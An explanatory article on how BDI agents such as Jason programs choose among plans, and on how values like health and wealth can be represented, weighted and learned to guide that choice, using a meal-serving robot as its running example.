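# Representing and reasoning with values in BDI agent architectures

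## What is a BDI agent, and where does it have to choose?

A belief-desire-intention agent, or BDI agent, is a computer program that pursues goals by choosing among plans a programmer wrote in advance. Its beliefs are the information it holds about its surroundings. Its desires, or goals, are what it aims to bring about, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to carrying out. The design suits software that has to act in a changing environment without working out every action from scratch. Most goals come with several plans, so the agent must repeatedly choose between them. Values, meaning lasting standards such as health or wealth, are one possible guide to that choice. *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) applies them to a robot that orders and serves meals to an elderly person.

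### From Bratman to Jason

BDI agents are based on an idea from the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 book *Intention, Plans and Practical Reason*, which argues that an intention differs from a desire because it involves commitment. Someone may want both to visit a friend tonight and to stay at home, but once they intend to visit, they stop weighing the two and make further plans around the visit, such as which train to take and what to bring. *BDI Agent Architectures* (De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, 2020), a survey of the field, describes two stages in Bratman's practical reasoning: deliberation, which settles what to bring about, and means-ends reasoning, which settles how, usually by adopting a known recipe. In the survey's summary, the reasoner weighs options in light of what it "believes, desires, values and cares about". BDI software kept the beliefs, desires and intentions from this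 philosophy but left out the values.

That software dates from the same year, when Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky published the Procedural Reasoning System. Anand Rao and Georgeff later gave the three attitudes a formal logic, then simplified it heavily so that a computer could run it. In this version, the program stores only its beliefs explicitly. A desire becomes an event that triggers a ready-made plan, and the intentions are the stack of plans under way. In 1996 Rao reduced this style of programming to a small abstract language, AgentSpeak(L). Jason, a Java program that runs an extended version of AgentSpeak, made the language usable in practice. Its manual, *Jason* (Bordini and Hübner, 2007), describes both the language and how Jason runs it.

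None of this made values a separate component of the architecture. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, still count an agent's preferences and values among its desires.

### The parts of a plan

Here are four plans in Jason's notation for a much simplified meal robot:

```
+hungry(user) <- !serve_meal.

+!serve_meal : in_freezer(Dish)
    <- defrost(Dish); !cook(Dish); serve(Dish).

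+!serve_meal : open(pizzeria)
    <- !fetch(pizza); serve(pizza).

+!serve_meal
    <- toast(bread); serve(bread).
```

The part before the colon is the trigger, the event to which the plan responds. A plus sign marks something new, which is a belief in the first plan (the user is hungry) and a goal in the other three. An exclamation mark distinguishes a goal from a belief. The context condition, between the colon and the arrow, is a test on the agent's current beliefs. The agent can use the frozen-meal plan only if it believes there is a dish in the freezer. The capital letter in *Dish* marks it as a variable, which the test fills in with whatever dish it finds. A plan without a context condition, like the one for toast, is always available. The body, after the arrow, is a sequence of steps separated by semicolons. Some steps are actions the robot can perform directly, such as *defrost*.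 Others, again marked with an exclamation mark, are sub-goals, and each needs its own plan (the listing leaves out the plans for *cook* and *fetch*).

The body of the frozen-meal plan specifies that the dish needs cooking, but not how. The agent chooses a cooking method only when it reaches that step.

### One turn of the cycle

The interpreter is the program that runs the agent. It repeats one cycle for as long as the agent is on. Williams explains each part of the cycle in *Lecture 21*, from a robotics course at the University of Liverpool.

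The agent's reasoning cycle begins with sensor readings, which arrive as short logical statements such as *hungry(user)*. The interpreter compares them with the stored beliefs, adds what is new and deletes what the sensors no longer report. Each change is an event that joins a queue, and the interpreter processes one event per cycle, by default the oldest. Suppose that event is the new belief that the user is hungry. The interpreter collects the relevant plans, which are those whose trigger matches the event. Here there is only one, and it has no context condition, so the interpreter adopts it as a new intention and executes its first step. That step is the sub-goal *serve_meal*, which joins the queue as a new event.

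On a later turn the interpreter takes up *serve_meal*, and this time three plans are relevant. It checks each plan's context condition against the agent's beliefs, and the plans that pass are called applicable. If the freezer is stocked and the pizzeria is open, all three are applicable. The interpreter selects one and places it on top of the plan that produced the *serve_meal* goal, so an intention is a stack of plans with the most specific on top. The interpreter then picks an intention and executes the next step of its top plan. The stack grows when sub-goals are added and shrinks as steps finish.

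The interpreter therefore makes three choices in each turn: which event to take up, which applicable plan to adopt, and which intention to advance. The choices of event and intention determine what gets attention first. Only the choice of plan determines *how* the robot feeds its user, and Cranefield and colleagues want values to guide that choice.

### The tree of choices

Programmers and researchers often draw the options open to an agent as a goal-plan tree. This one is a cut-down version of the tree that Cranefield and colleagues use for their meal robot:

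```
GOAL  the user eats
└─ PLAN  arrange a meal
   ├─ GOAL  choose a dish
   │  ├─ PLAN  pizza
   │  │  └─ GOAL  choose a pizzeria
   │  │     ├─ PLAN  the local one
   │  │     └─ PLAN  the multinational one
   │  ├─ PLAN  frozen meal
   │  └─ PLAN  toast
   ├─ GOAL  prepare the dish
   │  ├─ PLAN  fetch the pizza
   │  ├─ PLAN  heat the frozen meal
   │  └─ PLAN  make toast
   └─ GOAL  eat the dish
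      └─ PLAN  eat it
```

The branches under a goal are alternative plans, joined by "or" because the agent needs only one of them to achieve the goal. The branches under a plan are sub-goals, joined by "and" because the plan succeeds only if the agent achieves all of them. In Jason, the agent pursues these sub-goals in the order written. A course of action consists of one plan choice for every goal that arises on the way to the top goal.

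The choices depend on one another. There are four ways to settle on a dish (two of them pizza) and three ways to prepare one, but only four of the twelve combinations are consistent. A robot that has chosen toast, for example, should not go to the pizzeria. In an ordinary program, context conditions rule out the inconsistent combinations. The plan for fetching a pizza tests whether pizza was the choice.

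Such a tree never ends if a plan has its own goal among its sub-goals, as happens whenever a programmer writes a loop in this style. Cranefield and colleagues exclude these cycles.

The interpreter expands the tree one goal at a time rather than evaluating it as a whole, so it selects a dish before reaching the goal of preparing it. This often does no harm, but Cranefield and colleagues give the example of a dieter who eats cake on a birthday. Eating the cake is a reasonable balance between enjoyment and health, and walking to the shop for it instead of driving would be better still. Health is relevant to both the eating and the transport, but in a BDI program these are separate goals, which the interpreter handles on separate turns.

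### What decides when several plans apply

The BDI model does not specify how an agent should choose among its options. In their account of AgentSpeak(L), Bordini and Hübner leave its three selection functions undefined and treat the choices as non-deterministic, adding that earlier work had not explained how a designer should specify these functions. Léveillé (2025), in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, says only that AgentSpeak selects one plan if an agent could adopt several. Nunes and Luck, in *Softgoal-based Plan Selection in Model-driven BDI Agents* (2014), count the freedom to choose among plans as a benefit of the model, but point out that somebody has to supply the selection algorithm.

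When several plans are applicable, Jason chooses between them with a function called *selectOption*. The default version in the 2007 manual removes the first plan from the list and returns it, with the comment "normally there is no need to change this". The list follows the order of the plans in the source file. The meal robot above therefore serves a frozen dinner whenever the freezer is stocked, because the programmer happened to write that plan first. If the toast plan came first, the robot would always serve toast, since that plan has no context condition and always applies.

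Programmers learn to work with the rule that the agent runs the first applicable plan, but it can still lead to mistakes. *Advanced Jason*, a set of slides for a course on multi-agent systems, describes an agent that wanders around a grid looking for gold. One plan makes a random move and has no context condition. The other applies when the agent sees gold, and records its location. If the random move comes first, the agent never uses the gold plan. If the gold plan comes first, the agent gets stuck at the first piece it sees, because the context condition is still true after the location is recorded and the agent chooses the same plan on every later turn. Since neither order works, the programmer has to rewrite the plans.

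File order matters again when a plan fails. In the textbook picture, which Airiau gives in *BDI programming*, an agent with two applicable plans for a goal tries the second if the first fails. Jason leaves recovery to the programmer. According to the project's FAQ, a failure produces a new event, and the programmer has to write a plan for it, which typically posts the original goal again. The interpreter then rechecks all the context conditions, which has the advantage of using up-to-date beliefs. But if the failed plan is still applicable and still comes first in the file, the default rule will pick it again, unless the programmer has kept a record of what the agent has already tried.

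A programmer can avoid relying on file order by writing context conditions so narrow that only one plan ever applies. But this scatters the criteria for choosing across the plan library, and adding a fourth kind of meal means revisiting the conditions on the other three. Cranefield and colleagues accept that file order or some built-in criterion, such as saving time, usually works well for an agent whose goals all concern one type of situation. They doubt that it works as well for companion robots and health coaches, whose tasks are largely unrelated and call for different criteria.

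A Jason user can also replace the rule by writing a new *selectOption* in Java, and Jason's *Class Agent* documentation still lists the method. Bordini and Hübner suggest labelling plans with numbers, such as a chance of success of 0.7 and an expected payoff of 0.9, for a custom function to compare, though the release they describe did not include such a function. JACK, another BDI platform, uses plans that choose between other plans. Whenever more than one plan is applicable, JACK raises a special goal, and the plan for that goal might pick the candidate that has succeeded most often. De Silva and colleagues judge that in many languages changing the default amounts to re-implementing part of the interpreter. A replacement for *selectOption* still receives only the plans for the current goal, so if it is to consider what each plan will lead to further down the tree, its author has to program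 that too.

### What a constraint solver does

Choosing a whole course of action at once is a different kind of problem, and general-purpose software for it already exists. A constraint solver takes variables, the possible settings for each, and a list of conditions, and finds settings that meet all the conditions. Many solvers can also minimize or maximize a quantity, called the objective. The user describes the problem and does not have to write the search procedure.

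Suppose the meal robot has to stock up for four evenings with *x* frozen dinners and *y* pizzas. It needs four meals, so *x* + *y* = 4, and the freezer has room for three dinners, so *x* ≤ 3. Both *x* and *y* must be whole numbers of zero or more, which leaves four solutions: (3, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3) and (0, 4). A frozen dinner costs 4 euros and a pizza 10, and the objective is to minimise 4*x* + 10*y*. The four solutions cost 22, 28, 34 and 40 euros, so the solver returns three dinners and one pizza. If the user insists on pizza at least twice, the programmer adds the condition *y* ≥ 2, and the answer becomes two of each, at 28 euros.

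Choosing *y* on its own would have given the wrong answer, because the cheapest number of pizzas is zero, which requires four frozen dinners and a bigger freezer. The choices of dish and preparation in the goal-plan tree depend on each other in the same way, and a variable can represent which plan to use as well as the number of pizzas.

### Three ways to leave the model unchanged

People who extend BDI agents often say that their method leaves the existing machinery unchanged. They may mean that the agent gets no new mental attitude beyond belief, desire and intention. De Silva and colleagues limit their survey to architectures of this kind, excluding those that add, for example, obligations. They may instead mean that the programming language stays the same, so programmers can write code as before. Or they may mean that the interpreter stays the same, even if a program is changed before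 the interpreter runs it.

A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026) add no new attitude in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, the full version of a 2020 abstract. But they add new parts to the plan, including a condition that ends it once the agent has reached the goal, and they had to extend two interpreters to run such plans. A custom *selectOption* leaves the language unchanged but replaces part of the interpreter, though Jason's designers meant people to replace that part. Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers let the programmer write preferences into the agent's script and compile them, before the agent starts, into ordinary plans with priorities. This extends the programmer's notation, but any AgentSpeak-like interpreter can run the output.

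Cranefield and colleagues claim that their method requires no change to the BDI language or its implementation. The Jason interpreter does run unmodified, but the language is unchanged only in the program that Jason receives. The programmer also writes labels for how much a plan raises or lowers each value, and uses a new construct, VBR(G), to pursue goal G with value-based reasoning, which a preprocessor translates into ordinary Jason. The agent's beliefs, goals and intentions stay the same, but the system must now keep a running record of how well each value is satisfied. A strict reader could count that record as a fourth attitude, stored outside the interpreter.

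## What is a value, and how does it differ from a goal, a preference or a norm?

A value is a general and lasting standard for comparing situations, such as health, wealth or honesty. Cranefield and colleagues attribute two core properties to values, generality and comparison. Values are general because the same value applies in many situations, so eating well, exercising and avoiding stress all contribute to health. They also allow comparison, so a salad is better than a pizza by the standard of health. Value-based plan selection depends on both properties. Generality lets an agent judge eating a birthday cake and walking to the shop to buy it by the same standard, and comparison lets it rank the plans it could choose.

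Values are abstract and depend on context, which makes them hard to measure directly. Cranefield and colleagues give the example of wealth, which can include assets other than money, although the amount of money someone owns is a workable approximation. But a robot that relied on its user's bank balance would count the sale of the user's flat as a gain in wealth, even though the user was no richer.

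Cranefield and colleagues cite the psychologists Maria Miceli and Cristiano Castelfranchi on the consequences of judging values through such indirect measures. In *A cognitive approach to values* (1989), Miceli and Castelfranchi describe holding a value as judging something to be good without specifying, and perhaps without knowing, what it is good for. Anyone can test whether a sharp knife is good for cutting, but a person who values honesty considers it simply good. They use this to explain why values are indefinite and why no evidence can refute them. It also means that no measurement can prove that a bank balance is the right stand-in for wealth, so somebody has to decide that it is close enough.

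### Schwartz's ten values

Much of the computing work on values uses a list of values from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. He derives ten values from three requirements of human existence: the biological needs of individuals, the demands of coordinated interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for example, is on the list because groups last only if their members restrain impulses that would hurt others.

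| Group | Value | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success by social standards |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
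| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of acts likely to upset others or violate expectations |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one knows well |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as universalism and self-direction, have similar motivations, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz gives the example that seeking success for oneself is likely to get in the way of helping others (achievement against benevolence), but that this success probably strengthens one's authority (achievement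 with power).

Schwartz (2022) writes that people pursue opposing values, but through different acts and at different times. Cranefield and colleagues write that such values need to be balanced. For example, an employer who pays low wages gains at the employees' expense, but wages that are too high may bankrupt the company and leave everyone worse off. An agent that follows Schwartz's theory therefore has to balance its values over a series of choices, since a single choice will often favour one value over the other.

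The theory's best-known claim is that people share these values but differ in the priority they give them. Schwartz found the same pattern of conflict and compatibility in samples from 67 nations. Researchers in 18 countries also added values they thought might be missing from the list, but these fitted into the existing ten. This appeals to designers, who can keep one set of values for all users and adjust only the priorities. Cranefield and colleagues add that a person's values are fairly stable over a lifetime, which makes them a steadier basis for decisions than momentary wishes.

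Average priorities are also similar across cultures. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found that benevolence, self-direction and universalism consistently ranked as most important, and power, tradition and stimulation as least important. In 83% of their samples, the ranking had a correlation of at least 0.80 with this common order. Individuals differ much more, so these averages could give a meal robot a reasonable starting point, but not the priorities of the person it serves.

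The division of Schwartz's circle into ten values is less well established than the circle itself. *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*, a working paper on data from the European Social Survey, reports that analysts could separate only four of the ten values and suggested merging the other six into three pairs. It also reports an alternative explanation, that the choice of survey questions was at fault. Schwartz (2012) instead divided the circle into 19 narrower values. Because the circle represents a continuum, the boundaries between values are partly a matter of convenience.

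### One meal, five concepts

Suppose the meal robot's user gets hungry at 9:30 p.m. The robot's *goal* is that the user eats. A goal is a state of affairs to bring about, and this one is achieved once the user has eaten. Health is a *value*, relevant both to tonight's dinner and to tomorrow's choice between walking and driving.

The robot could describe toast as quick, cheap and poor in nutrients. Each of these descriptions is a *valuing*, a term from the psychologist Bertram Malle's research on how people explain what they do. According to Knobe and Malle, people most often explain intentional behaviour by citing reasons, which are beliefs, desires or valuings. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, follows Malle in defining a valuing as a direct sign of a positive or negative attitude to an action or its results, and gives the example of someone appreciating snow. Unlike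 a valuing, which concerns one particular option, a value is a standard for judging any number of options. For example, "poor in nutrients" counts against toast because the user values health.

A *preference* ranks one option above another, such as the frozen dinner over the pizza tonight. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues base preferences on the valuings of the options together with the agent's values, and note that some valuings matter more than others in a given context. A preference can therefore change while the values stay the same. On the user's birthday, the robot might prefer the pizza because enjoyment matters more that evening, even though it still values health just as much in general.

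Now suppose the building forbids residents to cook after ten o'clock and fines those who do. This rule is a *norm*. Norms come from a group, concern a specific kind of act and usually carry a consequence, which the robot can weigh when deciding whether to obey. Winikoff and colleagues distinguish legal norms like this one, which people explicitly agree on, from social norms, which grow out of repeated behaviour and disappear when people stop following them. Schwartz separates values from norms by scope, since norms usually refer to particular actions or situations. Cranefield and colleagues point out that people often choose their norms and long-term goals based on their values, so values also influence many decisions in which nobody thinks of them. The building's residents, for example, may have adopted the cooking ban because they value safety.

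Researchers do not always distinguish these terms. In their 2025 survey, *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner found articles that use "valuings" to mean preferences. They also consider the relation between preferences and values unclear. If someone prefers apples to oranges because of the taste, then taste is the more important value, and the ranking of the fruit follows from it. Without knowing the reason, we might take the preference for a ranking of two values, having apples and having oranges. In the terminology used here, taste is the value and the ranking of apples over oranges is the preference.

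### Is a value only another desire?

A sceptic could accept all this and still ask why an agent with desires also needs values. Schwartz defines values as a kind of goal. Cranefield and colleagues say that one can see a value as "a very abstract goal", and Agiollo and Omicini count values among an agent's desires. Perhaps the robot needs only the additional goal that its user be healthy.

One difference between a value and an ordinary goal is that an agent can achieve the goal and then drop it. The goal of serving a meal is finished when the user has eaten, but the robot must keep considering health, however healthy the meal was. Another difference is that each goal in a BDI interpreter triggers only its own plans, while a value has to influence choices under many goals. The goal of keeping the user healthy might trigger a plan to suggest a walk, but it would not affect the choice between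 pizza and toast, because those plans belong to the goal of serving a meal. Health as a value has to influence that choice too. *Decisions Based upon Multiple Values*, which presents an agent architecture built from beliefs, values and goals, also treats values as separate, on the grounds that an agent's preferences cannot be reduced to its beliefs and goals.

Some less ordinary goals are harder to distinguish from values. Morgan and Wyner describe a scheme by Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon that includes maintenance goals, which are goals to keep something true. Keeping the freezer stocked is one example, and like a value, it never ends. Unlike a value, it doesn't rank two plans that both keep the freezer stocked, because the freezer is either stocked or not. But Tomasz Zurek and Michail Mokkas, whom the review also covers, define "unreachable" goals, which are goals to promote a value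 as much as possible. Such a goal has no end and allows for degrees, so little except the name distinguishes it from a value.

In the model of Cranefield and colleagues, values resemble goals. Each value has a target level, and a value well above its target may have little priority in the next decision, rather like a goal that the agent has achieved. Unlike an achieved goal, the value becomes important again as satisfaction fades over time. Miceli and Castelfranchi call value a "borderline mental object", related to goals but also a kind of evaluation. For a BDI programmer, the argument from the interpreter is more useful, because the program needs something that can rank the plans for other goals, whether it is called a value or an abstract desire.

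### From abstract values to goals

Tzeng and Dignum (2025) conclude in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that Schwartz's values are usually too abstract to link directly to behaviour. They imagine a dispute over a factory that pollutes its region. One person defends the factory because it brings the community jobs and prosperity, and another opposes it because the pollution harms the community. Both appeal to self-transcendence, so knowing that someone cares about this value is not enough to predict what they will do.

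Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, proposed a values hierarchy for engineers who face this problem, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. In slides hosted by KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, he distinguishes between conceptualising a value, which clarifies what it means in general, and specifying it, which makes it definite enough to guide decisions in a particular context. Designers move down the hierarchy by specifying, and each lower item is there "for the sake of" the one above it.

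*How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from the European farming-technology project IoF2020, uses autonomy as an example. One norm that serves autonomy is not to steer users' decisions. A requirement that serves this norm is that the system always show users their options. The guide stresses that designers translate values into norms and norms into requirements rather than deducing them, so two teams could start from autonomy and arrive at different requirements.

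Cranefield and colleagues adapt the hierarchy to their meal robot, replacing the norms with concrete values and the design requirements with the agent's goals. Van de Poel's norms are instructions to a designer, unlike rules such as the cooking ban. The robot's main value is to support its user. Below it are three of Schwartz's four groups (self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence), followed by four concrete values: following the user's decision, health, wealth and sustainability. Each concrete value has a goal, so the robot tries to serve a meal that is desired, healthy, cheap or sustainable. It serves a sustainable meal for the sake of sustainability, which it promotes for the sake of the user's self-transcendence.

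Few meals meet all four goals. If the meal the user wants is neither healthy nor sustainable, the choice depends on the priorities among the values. Schwartz's surveys support only the upper part of this tree. Health is not one of his ten values, and the designers placed it in the tree by their own judgement.

### Values in the code and values in the behaviour

Morgan and Wyner's review of 57 articles gives an idea of how typical these definitions are. They searched three databases for work published since 2000 that used the phrase "value-based reasoning" or "value-based argumentation", and kept 37 of 361 results after reading titles and abstracts. The other 20 articles came from two specialist workshops. They answered nine questions about each article, including how it defined values, goals and norms and how it linked values to goals.

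Many of the articles do not define "value" at all. Among those that do, the consensus is that values are "abstract principles that guide behaviour". Some authors mean standards for comparing one state of the world with another, and others mean broad motivating goals in Schwartz's sense. These two meanings roughly match the two properties that Cranefield and colleagues combine. Authors who cite Schwartz often use only some of his ten values. Morgan and Wyner think this may weaken the theory, since it depends on how the values relate to each other. The consensus may also be narrower than one would expect from 57 articles, because the search phrases favour research on argumentation, which models how arguments defeat one another, and Bench-Capon and Zurek each contributed to eight of the articles.

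The review also separates programs that represent values explicitly from programs whose behaviour merely reflects them. Its example of the second kind is Joaquín Arias and colleagues' system for allocating school places, which is meant to promote equality in education. The program has rules about such things as whether a pupil has a disability or has passed a grade threshold, but no part of it represents equality itself. Only four of the articles take this implicit approach. Most of the others represent values explicitly as objects that an action can promote or demote, and a smaller number use functions that score a state or an action.

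The same distinction applies to the meal robot. A programmer who cares about health could put the frozen-meal plan first in the source file. The robot's behaviour would then reflect the value of health, but the program would not represent that value. If the user later became short of money, the programmer would have to reorder the plans. In Cranefield and colleagues' system, health and wealth are separate quantities, and their relative importance can change without any change to the plans.

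Tzeng and Dignum draw the distinction differently. They call a method implicit if it relies on patterns in data, and explicit if it translates values into a structured form such as logic or a utility function. The school system is hard to place in their scheme because it consists of hand-written logical rules that contain no reference to the value it serves. Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, defines a "value-aware" system as one whose behaviour matches human values and which also represents those values formally and can use them to explain what it does.

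## How are values turned into numbers, and where do the numbers come from?

The model of Cranefield and colleagues represents a value such as health with several numbers: a target, the value's present level, and weights for how much health matters to each goal. Labels on the plans raise or lower the present level, and a short formula combines all these numbers into the value's current importance. The formula is easy to apply once the numbers are supplied. In 2017 the programmer supplied them, and researchers have since tried using learning algorithms and language models.

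### From annotations to current importance

In the meal robot's tree, choosing pizza has the label "Desire: +20", which is called a value annotation. Desire here means following the user's wishes. Eating the pizza has the annotation "Health: −5". Walking to the local pizzeria to buy it adds 4 to health and 10 to sustainability, and subtracts 20 from wealth.

These amounts change the value state, S(v), which is the current level of value *v*. The target, T(v), is on the same scale, so a state below the target means the value needs attention. For simplicity, Cranefield and colleagues keep the targets constant for the life of the agent. The states also fall on their own, a process called decay. For example, someone who has gone without coffee for a long time has a low state for hedonism, and satisfying that value becomes more urgent. The model doesn't specify the rate of decay, but it applies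 the same function to every concrete value. This is simple, but it makes satisfaction with one's savings fade as fast as the pleasure of a good dinner.

In *Simulations with Values*, Heidari, Jensen and Dignum model each value as a water tank that holds up to 100 units, loses 5 at every time step and fills up when the agent does something that serves the value.

The last ingredient is salience, sal(v,g), a weight for how much value *v* matters to goal *g*. Health might have a high salience for choosing a meal and a low one for choosing a film. The current importance of a value is then:

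```
CI(v) = sal(v,g) × f(T(v) − S(v)),   where f(x) = (max(x, 0))²
```

The function *f* takes the shortfall, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and squares it. Cranefield and colleagues give an example in which all four targets are 100 and all saliences are equal. With each salience set to 1, the formula gives:

| Value | Target | State | Shortfall | Current importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
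| Desire | 100 | 110 | −10 | 0 |
| Health | 100 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Wealth | 100 | 80 | 20 | 400 |
| Sustainability | 100 | 20 | 80 | 6,400 |

Desire is above its target, so it currently has no importance, while health is 50 points short and has an importance of 50² = 2,500. If the user then spends a week on a healthy but dull diet, health rises to 90 and desire decays to 60. The importance of health drops to 10² = 100, and that of desire rises to 40² = 1,600. The order has reversed although the targets and saliences are the same, which is how the model combines stable values with changing priorities.

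A high salience cannot make up for a missing shortfall, since any salience multiplied by zero is zero.

Priorities can also change if the programmer writes separate weights for each situation. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024) gives the example of an agent that weighs health at 0.6 and privacy at 0.4 during a pandemic, and the reverse in normal times. Such weights are easier to read than a formula, but the programmer has to foresee every situation. In the 2017 model, the programmer has to foresee only the goals, and the value states reflect recent events.

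Cranefield and colleagues add a design rule, based on Schwartz's circle, that two conflicting values should not both be important at the same time. The formula does not enforce this. If a programmer gives two opposed values the same target and salience, and the levels of both are low, both become important. Heidari and colleagues build the rule into their model by requiring the importance ratings of two opposite values to add up to roughly 100, so an agent that rates universalism at 70 can rate power only between 20 and 40.

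### What squaring does

Squaring makes large shortfalls count for more than small ones. A plan that adds 10 points to sustainability, which is 80 short, lowers that value's importance from 6,400 to 4,900, a drop of 1,500. Adding the same 10 points to wealth, which is 20 short, lowers its importance from 400 to 100, a drop of 300. If *f* returned the shortfall without squaring it, the drop would be 10 in both cases, and the agent would have no reason to favor the value that is further behind.

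Squaring also favours balance. Two values that are each 40 short of target have a combined importance of 3,200, but if one is 80 short and the other is on target, the total is 6,400. Without squaring, both totals would be 80. Since the solver looks for plans that make the total small, an agent that uses squaring tends not to let one value fall far short for the sake of the others.

Without the max in the formula, squaring would make a state of 110 as bad as 90, since both are 10 away from the target. The max ensures that a state above the target scores the same as one at the target, so the agent can use up the surplus without penalty.

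Cranefield and colleagues let the user specify a different *f*. One with a threshold might return zero for any shortfall under 30, so the agent would ignore small dips, including the wealth shortfall in the example above. Heidari and colleagues use a proportional rule, in which a value's priority is its shortfall as a percentage of its importance rating. A value rated 80 with a level of 60 gets a priority of 25, and one rated 40 with a level of 20 gets 50. If the ratings were targets in the 2017 formula, both values would be 20 short and equally important.

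The choice of scale can also change the result. If the programmer measured wealth in units half the size, with a target of 200 and a state of 160, its importance would rise from 400 to 1,600 even though the user was no poorer. Whoever writes the annotations therefore has to use a common scale, which may not be possible for values as different as health and wealth.

### Numbers written by hand

The tree for a single meal contains 18 annotation numbers. The programmer must also supply four targets, four starting states, a salience for each value and goal, a decay function and *f*. Cranefield and colleagues take the saliences as given and do not describe how to obtain the annotations.

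Errors in these numbers can build up, because the value state is a running total of annotations and decay, and the model never compares this total with the user's actual health. For example, if eating toast lowers the user's health by 5 points but the annotation is −10, the recorded state is 30 points too low after six meals of toast. If the true shortfall is 20, the robot uses 50 instead and treats health as more than six times as important as it should (2,500 instead of 400).

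A better measurement would help only if people agreed on what to measure. Osman points out that economists have many formulas for income inequality alone, including the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index. To avoid choosing a formula by guesswork, Osman's group is running a study with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. For each patient case, doctors mark whether a treatment promotes, demotes or does not affect four values from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. An algorithm then searches for the formulas that best fit their answers. Osman described the study as ongoing in 2025.

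### Learning the numbers from people's choices

*Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to learn both what a value means in a particular setting and how much weight a person gives it. The meaning, or grounding, is a score for how well each option serves the value. This score closely resembles an annotation, while the weight is closer to salience.

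In their example, a driver chooses between a congested route through the city centre and a slightly slower motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency (travel time) and −2.0 for sustainability (fuel). The motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency has twice the weight of sustainability, the city route totals 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway totals 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. The driver takes the motorway, even though it scores worse on efficiency, which has the larger weight.

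Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such weights depend on the units of measurement. Doubling the time scores to −3.6 and −4.2 while keeping the same weights would give −9.2 for the city and −9.6 for the motorway, so the driver would go through the city.

To learn the grounding, the algorithm needs an expert to compare pairs of action sequences, such as two trips, with respect to one value at a time. The expert's answer is a number *y* between 0 and 1. An answer of 0.5 means that both trips serve the value equally well, and an answer close to 1 means that the first is far better. The size of the difference matters because the agent will later have to decide whether a gain in sustainability makes up for a loss of time. The algorithm relates *y* to the two trips' scores, A and B, as follows:

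```
y = exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B))
```

It then adjusts a neural network until the network's scores match the expert's answers. People who find it hard to answer so precisely can rate each trip on a simple scale instead, and the same formula converts their ratings into an approximate *y*.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the weights from observed behaviour. The algorithm starts with initial weights, predicts how a person with those weights would act, compares the prediction with what the observed person did, and adjusts the weights until the two match.

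Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulations. In one, firefighters in a burning building balance professionalism against proximity, which here means saving lives at all costs. After training on 10,000 comparisons, the learned scores ranked new pairs of action sequences correctly about 99% of the time, and the algorithm recovered the firefighters' weights to within 0.002.

The other simulation used part of Shanghai's road network and added comfort as a third value. The learned scores were right every time, but some of the weights were not. One simulated driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The algorithm estimated these weights as about 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Both sets of weights led to the same routes. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so several sets of weights can explain the same trips. The error does not matter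 for predicting the driver's usual routes, but a system that used the weights to explain the driver's choices would wrongly attribute to the driver a concern for the environment. It might also choose badly on a road where saving time uses more fuel.

Both tests used simulated agents whose true scores the researchers had written themselves. In the road test, they defined sustainability as fuel consumption. The perfect result shows that the network can learn fuel consumption from comparisons, but the test did not check whether real drivers mean the same thing by sustainability.

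The method also assumes that everyone in a society understands each value roughly the same way. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows groups to have different priorities but keeps a shared meaning for each value, on the grounds that comparing the groups would otherwise be impossible.

The learned weights could not be used directly in the 2017 formula, because they are fixed. Suppose the meal robot's user orders pizza after the week of dull, healthy food. In the model of Cranefield and colleagues, the user may value health as much as ever but have had too little enjoyment lately. An algorithm that assumes fixed weights would infer from the order that the user cares less about health. To learn the numbers for the 2017 model, an algorithm would also have to estimate the targets, the value states and the decay.

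### Language models that score the options

Learning from comparisons requires people to rate examples in each new setting. A language model can instead score an option from a written description. *On the Quest for an NLP-Driven Framework for Value-Based Decision-Making* (Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez, 2025) presents an agent that does this with BERT, a language model for analysing text. With an added layer trained on labelled text, the model estimates how far a description promotes or demotes each of Schwartz's 19 narrower values. The agent uses these estimates to pick the option that best fits its own priorities.

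The model was tested on a simulated British election, using a short text on the ideology of each major party. An agent with left-wing priorities scored Labour at 0.073 and the Conservatives at 0.027, while a right-wing agent gave them 0.064 and 0.092. Of 200 slightly altered copies of these two agents, 98% voted like the original. This result mainly shows that small changes in priorities rarely change the vote, and is little evidence of whether the model interpreted the parties correctly.

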